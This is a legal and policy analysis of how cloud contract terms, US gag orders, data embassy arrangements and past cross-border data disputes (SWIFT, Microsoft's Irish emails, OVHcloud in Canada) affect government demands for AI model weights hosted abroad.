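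The same sentence does stop the provider from helping voluntarily, so an official who asks without an order should get nothing. Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report* states that the company would refuse to provide personal data voluntarily for surveillance under Executive Order 12333, which gives American agencies no power to compel companies. Once an official has a valid order, a contract can still affect how hard the provider contests it, how much it hands over and whether the customer finds out.

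### The usual promises

The EU's standard contractual clauses, published on EUR-Lex, contain most of the usual promises. In clause 14, both parties warrant that they have no reason to believe the recipient country's laws will prevent the recipient from fulfilling the contract. This warranty records the check that *Schrems II* requires. If the recipient later has reason to believe otherwise, it must tell the exporter. The exporter must then find a safeguard or suspend the transfers, and if it suspends them, it may end the contract. Clause 15 covers what the recipient must do when an authority demands data.

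Providers usually promise to send the authority to the customer first. Clause 15 does not require this, but AWS promises to make "every reasonable effort" to do so in a supplementary addendum, and Microsoft's policy is always to try when the customer is an organisation. Redirection helps a developer because its own lawyers can then contest the demand, but the prosecutor has to agree to the redirection.

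If redirection fails, clause 15 requires the provider, as recipient, to tell the exporter what data the authority wants, which authority is asking, the legal basis for the request, and how the provider responded. If a gag order forbids this, the provider must use its best efforts to have the ban lifted and keep a record of them. Google's promise is weaker. In a court filing, Google (2019) quoted its business contract as requiring only "commercially reasonable efforts" to notify. Its general cloud terms also excuse it from giving notice if it decides that doing so could obstruct a government investigation, so it might not notify the customer even without a gag order.

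Clause 15 also requires the recipient to review each demand and challenge it if there are reasonable grounds to consider it unlawful under the recipient's own law, international law or comity. The recipient must ask the court to suspend the demand during the challenge. There may be few such grounds for challenging an ordinary American warrant. AWS goes further for its European Sovereign Cloud and promises "all legally valid efforts" to challenge any demand that is overbroad or conflicts with EU or member-state law. A warrant for weights stored in the EU could well conflict with the GDPR or the Data Act. But AWS would still keep this promise if it objected, lost and then complied. None of these terms requires a company to defy a court and pay daily fines.

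Clause 15 and the AWS sovereign-cloud terms limit disclosure to the minimum that the order requires. This protects most of a large account when a prosecutor wants only a few emails. But when the warrant names a weights file, the minimum is the whole file. The limit might still keep training data and other versions of the model from the prosecutor.

Compensation is the least useful promise for a developer. Clause 12 makes each party liable for damage its breach causes the other, but a recipient that follows clause 15 and then obeys a valid order has probably not breached anything. An appendix to Microsoft's (2026) data protection terms offers compensation for some unlawful disclosures to non-EU governments, but the money goes not to the developer but to the people whose personal data Microsoft disclosed, who might include people named in the training data.

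Cloud contracts usually cap the developer's own claim. AWS's standard terms limit its liability to what the customer paid for the service over the previous 12 months. A developer that pays €5 million a year to host a model that cost €100 million to train could recover at most 5% of the training cost, and only by proving that a broken promise caused the loss. A large customer could try to negotiate a fixed payment for any disclosure to a non-EU authority, lawful or not, which would work like insurance. But a provider under a gag order could not pay without revealing the order.

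### Which promises cover weights

Much of the strongest wording covers only personal data. Clause 15 is narrower still, because it applies only to personal data that the exporter has transferred under the clauses. In Case A, a French developer stores its weights in an American provider's Frankfurt region. Developers in this position often sign with the provider's European subsidiary, and the file stays in Germany. There may therefore be no transfer, in which case clause 15 would not protect the file.

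AWS's contracts distinguish "Your Content" from "Customer Data". In the customer agreement, "Your Content" means the data and software that a customer puts on the service and the results it computes there. That includes weights, whether the developer uploads them or trains them on rented machines. In the supplementary addendum, "Customer Data" means personal data, and AWS's *Service Terms* apply the addendum using that definition. If a developer in the ordinary Frankfurt region has weights without personal data, AWS must notify it of an order for them where the law allows, according to the August 2026 agreement as reproduced by the contract-tracking site ConductAtlas. AWS has not promised to challenge the order. The sovereign-cloud terms include that promise for weights because they use "Your Content".

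Microsoft's *Privacy & Security Terms* similarly separate customer data from personal data. The main promises, to redirect orders and give notice of them, cover both, but the promises to challenge orders and compensate people are in an appendix that covers only personal data. Microsoft also defines customer data as data that the customer provides, which fits an uploaded file better than weights created by training on Microsoft's machines. A catch-all for the customer's confidential information probably covers such weights.

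| Terms | Scope | Cover weights without personal data? | Main promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard contractual clause 15 | Personal data transferred under the clauses | No | Notice, effort to lift a gag order, challenge, minimum disclosure |
| Microsoft, main data protection terms | Customer data and personal data | Yes | Redirection, notice |
| Microsoft, additional safeguards | Personal data under the GDPR | No | Effort to lift a gag order, challenge, compensation for individuals |
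| AWS customer agreement | All customer content | Yes | Notice |
| AWS supplementary addendum | Personal data | No | Redirection, notice, effort to lift a gag order, challenge |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud addendum | All customer content | Yes | Effort to lift a gag order, challenge, minimum disclosure |
| Google general cloud terms | Customer's confidential information | Yes | Reasonable efforts to notify |

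A developer could argue that its weights contain personal data and so qualify for the stronger terms, but it would also be accepting that the GDPR governs them. It would do better to negotiate a clause that extends every promise to model weights, training data and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training).

### A demand from service to disclosure

Suppose an American prosecutor serves a warrant on the provider's headquarters for the weights in Case A, and the contract contains all the usual promises.

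1. The provider's lawyers check that the warrant is valid and identifies the right account. Microsoft insists on a warrant for any customer content, although the Stored Communications Act also lists subpoenas and court orders. According to Google's filing, the Justice Department has itself used warrants for content as a matter of policy since 2013.
2. The provider asks the prosecutor to approach the developer instead.
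3. The provider notifies the developer. A gag order removes this step, and the provider can then only ask the prosecutor or the judge to lift or narrow the order.
4. The provider objects in court if it has grounds. A developer that knows about the warrant can file its own objection and alert its government.
5. If the objections fail, the provider copies the file and hands it over.
6. When the gag order expires, the provider tells the developer. Justice Department policy from October 2017 normally limits these orders to a year, but prosecutors can ask for more time.

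The loss of notice in step 3 also weakens the objection in step 4, because only the developer knows how it trained the model and what the file would reveal. Google argued in its filing that it cannot always raise customers' objections for them. According to Microsoft, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act forbids recipients from ever disclosing an order, so step 6 never happens for orders under that law.

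Some contracts try to alert customers to secret demands by having the provider regularly confirm that it has received none, so that a missing confirmation serves as a warning. The EDPB has suggested that data recipients do this. An American court might treat deliberately omitting the confirmation as a breach of the gag order. The warning could also come too late if the provider has already preserved the account for a prosecutor. Clause 16 normally requires the recipient to return or delete the data, but not when local law prohibits this.

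### Gag orders in court

The standard clauses' duty to give notice conflicts directly with American gag orders, as Alston & Bird's *A Practical Guide to Challenging Gag Orders* (2021) points out. Providers have sometimes resolved the conflict quickly by going to court. Microsoft's *Continued progress and support in fighting secrecy orders* (2021) describes two such challenges, filed in Maryland in December 2019 and in New York in September 2020. In each case, the government agreed about a month later to let the customer know.

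Google had less success in 2019, when a federal prosecutor in New York demanded account records for some of its business customers. The records included names, login times and network addresses, but not the contents of files. For a year, two gag orders barred Google from telling anyone about the demands. Google asked for permission to tell at least one appropriate official at each company. The district judge refused and held that Google lacked standing to challenge the orders.

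Google appealed, arguing that the gag orders violated its First Amendment right to free speech. The orders, which were meant to last one year, expired before the appeals court reached a decision. In May 2021, about two years into Google's dispute, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit dismissed its appeal and a similar one from Microsoft as moot in *Microsoft Corporation v. United States of America* (2021). The court also set aside the lower courts' rulings against the companies, so neither side gained a precedent.

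Another provider did get a ruling on its gag orders, but lost. In *In the Matter of the Application of Subpoena 2018R00776* (2020), a grand jury was investigating an employee of a bankrupt cloud customer, and the provider wanted to notify only the customer's court-appointed trustee, who was not a suspect. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, and still upheld the orders because it thought grand jury secrecy required keeping everyone outside the process uninformed. This is a bad precedent for a developer that hopes its provider could at least warn a trusted lawyer.

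Courts do place some limits on gag orders. In *In re: Sealed Case* (2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled for the social media company X. Prosecutors had obtained an order that let them gag the recipient of any subpoena for user records in one investigation for a year. The court found this unlawful because the judge who issued the order had not determined that disclosure of each covered subpoena would cause harm. A judge cancelled the order at the government's request during the appeal, but the court decided the case anyway because such orders are too short-lived for courts to finish reviewing them. The ruling would not prevent an ordinary gag order attached to a single warrant for weights.

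Even after a gag order ends, the person whose data the government sought may never learn why it wanted secrecy. Prosecutors used such orders to stop Google from telling Jason Foster, then a Senate committee's chief investigative counsel, about a subpoena for his account data, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Gag Order Rulings Reveal A Digital Privacy Paradox*. Google later told him. When a nonprofit group sought the government's applications for the orders, the D.C. Circuit kept the disputed applications sealed, Grande (2026) reported in February in *DC Circ. Preserves Secrecy Of DOJ's Gag Orders On Google*.

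### The Justice Department's customer-first guidance

The U.S. Department of Justice encourages redirection. Its guidance, *Seeking Enterprise Customer Data Held by Cloud Service Providers* (2017), tells prosecutors to seek an organisation's data directly from the organisation, if this is practical and will not compromise the investigation. The department reasons that the organisation's lawyers can then find the relevant records and raise objections, as they could when the organisation kept the data on its own servers. The guidance also tells prosecutors to consider narrowing a gag order so that the provider can inform a suitable official at the organisation.

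Prosecutors might go straight to the cloud provider because they suspect that the customer will destroy evidence, have no trustworthy contact there, or doubt that its staff can isolate the data. They can also ask the provider to preserve a copy of the data before they approach the customer.

This guidance would help a developer that is only a bystander, for example when prosecutors are investigating one of its employees for fraud. It would help much less in a trade-secrets case where the developer is the suspect and the weights are the evidence. Prosecutors must also consider whether they can get the data from the customer at all. A French developer with no American business could ignore an American subpoena, so its provider is the easier route unless the prosecutor is willing to wait for a treaty request. Because the guidance is advice, the developer probably could not get a warrant cancelled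 by showing that the prosecutor ignored it.

A developer can still make redirection more likely by naming a reliable contact in advance. According to the guidance, providers can often redirect investigators when a customer has done this. An outside lawyer in the United States would be a better contact than an engineer who might come under suspicion.

### What the providers have disclosed

Microsoft publishes the most detailed figures on customer content stored outside the United States. In the second half of 2025, it received 190 law-enforcement requests worldwide for the data of enterprise customers (companies, public bodies and educational institutions), compared with 27,412 for consumers' data. Microsoft had to disclose enterprise content in 45 cases, 31 of them to American authorities. It gave those authorities content that three non-American customers had stored outside the United States.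 One of these customers was in the EU or the European Free Trade Association, which includes Norway and Switzerland.

| Period | Enterprise requests worldwide | Non-US customers whose content, stored outside the US, went to US law enforcement | In the EU or EFTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 166 | 1 | 0 |
| July–December 2024 | 173 | 5 | 0 |
| January–June 2025 | 168 | 5 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 190 | 3 | 1 |

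The European customer in the first half of 2025 was a contractor for the US government, according to Microsoft's *Government Requests Report*. Microsoft has not described the European customer in the second half.

A developer would probably keep its weights on Azure, Microsoft's cloud storage and computing service. In 2024 and 2025, Microsoft disclosed an enterprise customer's Azure content to law enforcement twice, once in the first half of each year. In the 2025 case, an attacker had created the content on the customer's account, and the customer agreed to the disclosure.

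Amazon stated in 2025 that it had not given the US government any enterprise or government content stored outside the United States since it began reporting the figure in 2020. Google's first breakdown of government requests for enterprise data covers the second half of 2019 and does not show where the data was stored. *Providing transparency into government requests for enterprise data* (Chavez, 2020), written by a Google Cloud vice-president, reports 282 requests. Google produced data from its office software in 152 cases and no data from Google Cloud Platform, its equivalent of Azure.

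Two Canadian lawyers, Fekete and Salloum (2025), argue in *Data sovereignty in light of the CLOUD Act* that such disclosures are very rare, and these low numbers support them. They add that trade secrets seldom matter to a criminal investigation. But the figures mostly reflect how often investigators want companies' files, so they are weak evidence of how well a provider would resist if investigators wanted a particular model. American investigators regularly use the same power to seek consumers' data. Microsoft received 115 American warrants for consumer content stored abroad in the second half of 2025. The reports also count requests and customers, not the value of the data, and a developer can lose its main asset in a single disclosure.

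All these enterprise figures exclude national security demands, which American law lets companies publish only after a six-month delay and in ranges of 500. For the first half of 2025, Microsoft reported between 0 and 499 orders for content under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, affecting between 33,500 and 33,999 accounts. It did not separate consumers' accounts from organisations' accounts, or break the total down by where the data was stored. The zero for Azure in the law-enforcement report therefore does not rule out intelligence collection from an Azure customer.

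### Microsoft's testimony to the French Senate

On 10 June 2025, Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. He said that Microsoft rejects unfounded American demands for data, asks the authorities to go to the customer instead, and seeks permission to notify the customer if it has to disclose data. Senator Dany Wattebled then asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never give the American government French citizens' data held under contracts with UGAP, the state purchasing agency, without the French authorities' consent.

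Carniaux answered that he could not guarantee it, but that it had never happened. This was the only accurate answer a company under American jurisdiction could give, because no contract lets it promise to disobey a valid order. Many later accounts quoted only the first part, as if he had admitted that the US government was already taking French data.

His statement about the past concerned French public-sector data and is consistent with Microsoft's reports for 2024, which show no cross-border disclosures for customers in the EU or EFTA. But Microsoft's report for the half-year in which he testified lists a disclosure of content belonging to an EU customer, the American government contractor.

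## Data embassies and hosting under another state's law

In a data embassy arrangement, the country where the servers stand gives up its power to search or seize them, under a treaty or statute. A cloud company cannot offer the same protection because it cannot promise to disobey a valid order. The arrangement is meant to remove the main threat in Case C, where an American developer stores its weights in a Gulf data centre and worries about the local police and courts.

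### The Estonia–Luxembourg agreement

Estonia and Luxembourg signed the first data embassy agreement in June 2017. Cyberattacks had knocked out Estonian banks, newspapers and government websites ten years earlier, and Estonia wanted copies of its essential records in a friendly country. GovInsider's *Estonia sets up “data embassy” in Luxembourg* mentions ten priority databases, including the treasury's information system, the business register and the identity documents database. Luxembourg's bill to approve the agreement, the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017), includes the full text.

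| Article | Protection | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (premises) | No search or seizure; Luxembourg officials may not enter without Estonia's approval | Luxembourg may presume approval in a fire or other dangerous emergency |
| 4 (security) | Luxembourg protects the premises as well as it protects itself | Applies only within Luxembourg |
| 5 (equipment) | Immunity from every form of legal process | Estonia must own the equipment |
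| 6 (data) | Data has the status of Estonian archives, which nobody may search or seize | The Republic of Estonia must have stored it |
| 8 (disputes) | Three arbitrators give a binding decision | Only the two governments can bring a case |
| 10 (duration) | No end date; either government can leave with 24 months' notice | Afterwards, Luxembourg may hand the archives only to Estonia's representative |

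The emergency exception allows entry to the premises but not access to the data. Firefighters could break down the door, but police who followed them in could not lawfully copy the drives.

Despite the name, the site is not an embassy. Luxembourg's government explains in the memorandum attached to the bill that the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations does not apply and that the agreement gives people no immunity. Even real embassies are not foreign soil, as Yeong, the head of the Singapore Academy of Law, points out in *Understanding Data Embassies and Corridors*. The host state's law still applies there, and the host state only agrees not to use certain powers. The 2017 text supports Yeong's view, because no clause replaces Luxembourg's law with Estonia's. Some lawyers, including Ghosh, Wade and Brown in *Saudi Arabia's Bold Move*, instead describe data embassies as part of the guest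 country's territory.

The agreement works well partly because Luxembourg's government IT centre provides the data centre services directly, without a commercial cloud company as intermediary. The centre's director, Patrick Houtsch, told Euronews (2019) that Estonia could have used a public cloud but would not have had the same guarantees.

An Estonian AI company could not simply put its weights under this agreement, since Article 6 covers only what the state stores. The state could deposit a model of its own, such as one trained on tax records. But Yeong describes the arrangement as an off-site backup, and a backup is much easier to protect than a model in service, which needs accelerators and frequent updates and handles a constant flow of user requests. Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021, also for government data.

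### Saudi Arabia's three kinds of hub

Saudi Arabia wants to offer data embassies to businesses as well. In April 2025, its communications regulator, CST (2025), asked for comments on a draft Global AI Hub Law and named major AI and cloud companies among the intended users. A hub is a data centre, or a physically separate part of one. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) and Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025) set out the three types:

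| | Private hub | Extended hub | Virtual hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | A foreign government | An operator, for itself or its subscribers | Customers of a provider based in Saudi Arabia |
| What it needs | A treaty with the guest country | A treaty and an agreement with the operator | Saudi approval of the provider and the foreign state |
| Whose law governs the data | The guest country's | The guest country's | That of the approved foreign state where the customer is domiciled or incorporated |
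| When Saudi authorities may intervene | Emergencies | As for a private hub, unless the parties agree otherwise | When they reasonably suspect harm to a state |
| Protection after termination | For the period in the treaty | For the period in the treaty | 120 days or longer |

An AI developer could not use a private hub, which is reserved for governments. An extended hub could suit a large developer that runs its own site, or one that rents from an approved operator. However, the draft does not make clear whether operators would get the same immunities as governments, according to CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025).

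A virtual hub would be the easiest type for a developer to use because it needs no treaty. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* explains that "customer content" includes software and data that a customer stores, transmits or processes through the hub. Model weights would almost certainly qualify, and the wording should cover weights trained in the hub as well as those uploaded to it. The courts and authorities of the customer's home state would have exclusive jurisdiction over this content.

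The exception is broad, though, and poses the greatest risk to the most capable models. Saudi authorities could still "take action" if they reasonably considered that hosting or processing the content could be a harmful act against Saudi Arabia or any other state, or could interfere in another state's internal affairs. Such a finding is hard to imagine for a database of insurance claims. But a leading AI model can help users find software flaws or write political propaganda, so an official could argue that merely running it in Saudi Arabia meets this test.

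Saudi Arabia's Council of Ministers could also end any arrangement if diplomatic relations broke down, or to protect national security or sovereignty. Commentators disagree about which hubs the 120-day period that follows would cover. Pinsent Masons applies it to hubs in general, and EnterpriseAM, a business news service, describes it as time for guest countries to retrieve their data. Al Tamimi & Company applies it only to virtual hubs and says the treaty would set the period for the other two types. Al Tamimi's reading is more convincing because it comes from an article-by-article summary.

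A developer could copy its weights out in minutes and would spend most of the 120 days looking for accelerators elsewhere. But according to Pinsent Masons, the law's provisions would still apply during this period, presumably including the power to act against harmful content. A government that wanted the weights could use that power without ending the arrangement.

The Saudi draft law is not in force. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* lists it as not enacted, and *Data embassies* (Nighat, 2026) still called it a draft in late August. No government appears to have announced a bilateral agreement under it.

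### Bahrain's law

Since 2018, Bahrain's Legislative Decree 56 has exempted customers' content in designated data centres from Bahraini law and given a foreign state's courts and authorities exclusive jurisdiction over it. Bahrain approves the arrangement one provider at a time, and Switzerland is among the foreign jurisdictions it has accepted, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* (2026).

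Yeong criticises the Bahraini approach because the foreign state need not agree to its new role, or even know about it. A developer that uses this approach to keep the host state's police away from its files might also lose their help. Suppose a technician in Bahrain steals a French developer's weights from a data centre where French law governs the content. Bahrain's authorities might decline to investigate because they have given up jurisdiction. French police cannot search a building in Bahrain without permission, and may have no staff who could gather the evidence remotely.

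A treaty can solve this problem by requiring both states to cooperate. The Saudi draft is meant to solve it for virtual hubs without a treaty. O'Connell (2025), a technology lawyer in Saudi Arabia, writes in *KSA* that foreign courts could order the production, disclosure or preservation of customer content, and that Saudi authorities would help enforce their final orders. A virtual hub would thus make it easier for the developer's own government to obtain the weights. In Case C, American authorities would gain Saudi help in enforcing an order they could already serve on the developer at home.

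Bahrain's protection also depends on a domestic statute, which Bahrain can amend or repeal without another country's consent. Luxembourg, by contrast, would have to give Estonia two years' notice before withdrawing its protection.

### An American operator inside a data embassy

A treaty binds only the states that join it, and a statute binds only the authorities of the state that passes it. Neither restricts the home government of the company that runs the servers. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* argues more generally that the region's data centres can keep data in the country without necessarily shielding it from the jurisdiction of their foreign operators' home states.

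American companies already sell services under this name. Oracle is opening more data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia and offers customers "digital embassies" (Nagraj, 2026, *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia*). No such product can waive the powers of the host state or the United States, because only each state can waive its own.

Suppose that Saudi Arabia enacts its law and a French developer rents a virtual hub from the Saudi subsidiary of an American cloud company. France is the designated state. The developer's weights would then be exposed to three governments in different ways:

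- Saudi police could not normally demand the file, because French courts would have exclusive jurisdiction over it. Saudi Arabia would keep its power to act against harmful content.
- A French court could order the subsidiary to produce the file, and Saudi authorities would help enforce the order.
- An American court could order the parent company to produce the file if the parent controlled it. The United States would not have agreed to anything, so the phrase "exclusive jurisdiction" in a Saudi statute would not bind the American judge.

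The developer would be in much the same position as in Case A, where its weights sit in an American provider's Frankfurt region. The hub might even weaken the provider's comity argument. Germany can tell an American court that it has a strong interest in files stored on its territory. Saudi Arabia would find it harder to make that argument after giving up jurisdiction over the content. France could still object on behalf of its company, but the servers would be thousands of kilometres from France.

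American law gives foreign states immunity from many lawsuits and seizures. Private companies cannot claim this immunity, so a government that used an American operator would have somewhat better protection than a private developer. But in *Republic of Argentina v. NML Capital* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that the immunity did not stop a creditor from demanding that two banks hand over records about Argentina's assets.

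Choosing a Saudi operator would remove the American parent but put the people who run the machines under Saudi law. The operator's managers could face pressure to cooperate with their own government, regardless of the hub law. Estonia also relies on its host's good faith, because Luxembourg's government runs the site where Estonia keeps its data. But the two countries are allies in the EU and NATO. Luxembourg also has little use for Estonia's land register, while a Gulf state spending heavily to become an AI power has an obvious reason to want a leading model's weights.

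The United States has its own interest in the hubs. EnterpriseAM, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Saudi law could let the United States keep control of computing power in data embassies and so prevent China from acquiring advanced military AI through Saudi companies. Analysts told Computer Weekly that embassy status could help Saudi Arabia obtain restricted American chips. If a later US–Saudi agreement served that purpose, American negotiators would want more oversight of the sites and would have little reason to offer a French customer protection from American warrants.

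### Who could enforce the protection

If Luxembourg seized Estonia's data, Estonia could demand arbitration. Each government would have two months to choose an arbitrator, and those two would choose a third. If the panel was incomplete after three months, either side could ask the president of the International Court of Justice to appoint the missing members. Arbitration can settle a dispute about access to a building, but a state that had copied a weights file would have months to use it before the panel met.

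A private developer could not start such a case itself. In an extended hub, it would have to persuade its government to act, and that government might care more about oil, arms sales or military bases than about one company's trade secret. With a virtual hub, there might be no treaty to enforce. The developer could sue the provider for breach of contract or challenge the Saudi authorities in a Saudi court. The authorities could cite the draft law's provision that nothing in it may be interpreted as prejudicing Saudi Arabia's security, diplomatic relations or sovereignty.

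A developer that wants stronger protection could ask its government to negotiate a treaty that explicitly covers model weights, gives companies the right to bring claims, and sets a large fixed payment for each breach. Investment treaties already let foreign companies take host states to arbitration, so the idea has precedent.

### The case for and against digital embassies

The World Economic Forum argues for the model, which it calls a digital embassy, because most countries cannot build enough AI infrastructure at home. According to ComplexDiscovery's summary of the Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), written with the consultancy Bain, annual investment in such infrastructure could exceed $400 billion by 2030. Only the United States and China come close to owning most of what they need. Land, water and electricity are also scarce in many places. At a Davos session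 described in Digital Watch's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI* (2026), Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said limited water and energy constrain new data centres.

On this view, most countries will have to use foreign machines anyway and would be better off with an agreement. The Forum offers a common framework so that governments don't have to negotiate each agreement from scratch. The framework covers political commitment, the legal basis, data management, technical safeguards and operating rules. *Boom in data embassies predicted as nations combat ‘digital bullseye’ risk* (Davison, 2026) reports that the research firm Gartner expects at least 15% of nations in volatile regions to have formal data embassy agreements by 2029, compared with only a few nations today.

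Nighat, a researcher at the Aapti Institute in India, doubts that many countries can copy Estonia. Estonia had spent decades moving its government online, found a stable host and could rely on EU law to support the agreement. Countries without these advantages may sign a treaty and gain little. Nighat also warns of "sovereignty washing", in which a data embassy hides continued dependence on American chips, software and cloud platforms. Even Estonia's project had help from Microsoft, Dell EMC and Ericsson.

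That last example is weaker evidence than Nighat suggests, because under the 2017 agreement Estonia owns the equipment and Luxembourg's government provides the rooms, so the suppliers need not have any access to the data. The criticism applies better to the Gulf projects, because an American company may run the whole service there. Nighat also points to the danger of attack by someone not bound by the host state's promise of inviolability. Drone strikes hit Amazon data centres in the region in March 2026.

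The Forum's framework partly answers the objection about foreign operators. It calls for a log of every request for access or disclosure, including requests from third parties, which an independent body such as a joint commission could review. An American gag order could forbid the operator to log a demand, so the commission might see a record of full compliance even after the operator had handed over the weights. A court would find it harder to override the framework's technical safeguards, especially end-to-end encryption in which no intermediary holds the keys.

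## What happened when governments made demands

Governments and courts have repeatedly demanded data that companies had stored abroad, encrypted or promised to delete. None of the disputes below concerned model weights, but the companies relied on shields that an AI developer might also use.

### SWIFT and the US Treasury

SWIFT is a bank-owned Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. A message typically names the payer, the recipient, their banks and the amount. In the early 2000s, SWIFT kept messages for 124 days at two centres, one in the Netherlands and one in Virginia. Each centre held a full copy so that the network could keep running if the other failed. A payment from Paris to Madrid therefore left a record in the United States.

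After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury wanted these messages to trace terrorists' money. It demanded them in bulk from the Virginia centre through administrative subpoenas, which an agency can issue without a judge. SWIFT did not challenge the subpoenas in court, but it negotiated conditions before handing over the data. The Treasury would search the messages only in terrorism investigations, SWIFT's representatives could watch the searches and stop them, and an outside firm would audit the programme. By the time the *New York Times* exposed the programme in June 2006, the Treasury had issued 64 subpoenas.

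European data protection law was the main legal shield, but it gave no protection while the programme was secret. Belgium's privacy commission ruled in September 2006, almost five years after the first subpoenas, that SWIFT had broken the law. It closed the case in 2008 without a penalty.

SWIFT got better results by moving the data. It opened a centre in Switzerland, and from the end of 2009 it kept messages between European banks only there and in the Netherlands. The Treasury could no longer get them from Virginia. It might have argued that SWIFT's American staff still controlled the European copies, but the US government negotiated with the EU instead. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement in February 2010 and approved a revised one that July. Under the agreement, which took effect in August 2010, a request goes through these steps:

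1. The Treasury sends SWIFT a request that specifies the types of data it wants and why, with a copy to Europol, the EU's police agency.
2. Europol checks that the request is necessary and as narrow as possible.
3. If Europol approves, SWIFT must send the data to the Treasury.
4. Treasury analysts may search for a person only if they already have reason to link that person to terrorism. Overseers, including some appointed by the EU, can block a search.

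The checks were weaker in practice than on paper. In 2011, Europol's own data protection supervisors found that Europol had approved the written requests even though they were too general to verify. Europol also receives leads from the programme, so it has an interest in keeping the programme running.

Chavez correctly cites SWIFT as evidence that Washington can limit its own power. The Treasury made some promises in 2007, while it still had access to the Virginia copy of the data, but it accepted European approval of each request only after SWIFT had moved the data out of its reach. The timing suggests that it accepted this limit because it had lost access.

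SWIFT could do this because it had no American parent. The same move would not help the French developer in Case A, whose weights are already in Frankfurt but on an American provider's servers. A developer that copies its weights to an American region as a backup, as SWIFT did with its data in Virginia, gives prosecutors a simpler target than the original. The agreement's limits on searches would also do little to protect the weights, because an agency that receives a weights file has the whole asset before it searches anything.

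### Microsoft's emails in Ireland

In December 2013, a magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft email account in a drug-trafficking investigation. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States, but refused to produce the messages, which it stored in Dublin. It argued that the Stored Communications Act did not give American judges power over data abroad and that prosecutors should ask Ireland for the messages under the two countries' treaty. Ireland told the courts that it would consider such a request quickly.

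Microsoft chose a data centre according to the country a customer entered when signing up, and did not check the answer, so one could not infer much about the user from where the emails were stored.

Two judges ruled for the government in 2014, and Microsoft agreed to be held in contempt so that it could appeal. In July 2016, the Second Circuit ruled for Microsoft. It reasoned that the Act protects privacy, and that any invasion of the user's privacy would happen in Dublin, where Microsoft would have to fetch the messages. The full court then split evenly on whether to rehear the case, which left the ruling in place.

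Other courts disagreed. In a 2017 case about Google, a federal judge in Pennsylvania held that the invasion of privacy would occur when the company disclosed the data in the United States. *Legal Access to the Global Cloud* lists judges in Wisconsin, California and Washington, D.C., who reached the same result that year. For a while, the protection of a file stored in Europe depended partly on which American court handled the warrant.

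The Supreme Court heard the Microsoft case in February 2018, but a month later Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which made clear that these warrants cover data abroad. Prosecutors obtained a new warrant under that law. In April, the Court declared the dispute moot and set aside the Second Circuit's ruling. Microsoft no longer had grounds to object, so it presumably handed over the emails.

This is the closest precedent for Case A. In both, an American provider stores a customer's content in Europe and receives a warrant under the Stored Communications Act. Microsoft's winning argument is no longer available, and a developer that had relied on it would have lost its protection when Congress passed the CLOUD Act. Microsoft had fought the warrant for years but supported the new law, which set clearer rules and created a way to make agreements with foreign governments, so even a provider that resists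 a demand may want a different outcome than its customer does.

Still, the emails stayed in Ireland for more than four years after the first warrant. Emails may be just as useful to a prosecutor after that long, but a leading AI model will probably have lost most of its commercial value. A developer could therefore benefit greatly from the delay even if its provider eventually loses the lawsuit, as long as the courts do not require disclosure during the appeal.

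### OVHcloud between Canada and France

The dispute over OVHcloud, a French provider, tests whether a blocking law can withstand a foreign order. On 19 April 2024, an Ontario court granted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police a production order for information linked to four internet addresses. The servers were in France, the United Kingdom and Australia. The order named both the French parent company and its Canadian subsidiary. According to *What digital sovereignty?* (2025), a critique by a Canadian lawyer who advises companies on police demands, the order arose from a national security investigation and covered subscriber details and metadata, but not the content of communications.

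OVHcloud argued that its Canadian subsidiary did not control the data and that its French parent was outside the court's jurisdiction. It also cited France's blocking statute, and the French government supported the company. heise online's *Canadian Court* reports that SISSE, the French economic security office, confirmed in two letters that handing over the data directly would be illegal. The French justice ministry promised to speed up a treaty request, and OVHcloud preserved the data for that request.

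On 25 September 2025, Judge Heather Perkins-McVey rejected all these arguments:

- The subsidiary had enough control because it had previously given police information about an address hosted in Germany, and was able to have data preserved.
- The parent had a "virtual presence" in Canada. The group ran data centres there, and its website presented it as one global business.
- French law did apply, but it was rarely enforced and there was no real risk of prosecution.
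- The treaty was optional, and police could choose the faster route.

*What digital sovereignty?* disputes each step of the argument. The idea of a virtual presence comes from *Brecknell*, a 2018 appeal in British Columbia about Craigslist, an American classified-advertising site. Craigslist had already said it would obey a Canadian order, so the court did not have to decide what happens when a foreign company refuses. *What digital sovereignty?* also argues that Canadian criminal law does not apply abroad unless Parliament clearly says so, which it has not done for production orders.

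His objection to the finding about the subsidiary is even stronger, because a subsidiary cannot give its parent orders. In a 2025 Quebec case, a court required Toronto-Dominion Bank to produce records held by a foreign subsidiary, but there the parent controlled the company that held the records, as is normal. OVHcloud's Canadian company had helped with the German address because its affiliate chose to cooperate. If such help counts as control, a subsidiary has good reason to stop helping police at all.

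The judge gave the blocking statute little weight, much as American courts have. SISSE's two letters made strikingly little difference. The treaty offer should also have counted for more, since France had promised to handle a request quickly and OVHcloud had already secured the evidence.

The judge gave OVHcloud until 27 October 2025 to comply. The company asked a higher Ontario court to review the ruling and suspend the deadline in the meantime. On 31 July 2026, OVHcloud (2026) announced in *OVHcloud Confirms Intent to Vigorously Contest Charges Related to Canadian Production Order* that Canadian authorities had charged both companies with failing to comply and with obstructing justice. OVHcloud said it would fight the charges and again urged Canada to use the treaty, under which France had offered to process a request within weeks. The statement does not mention a decision on the review.

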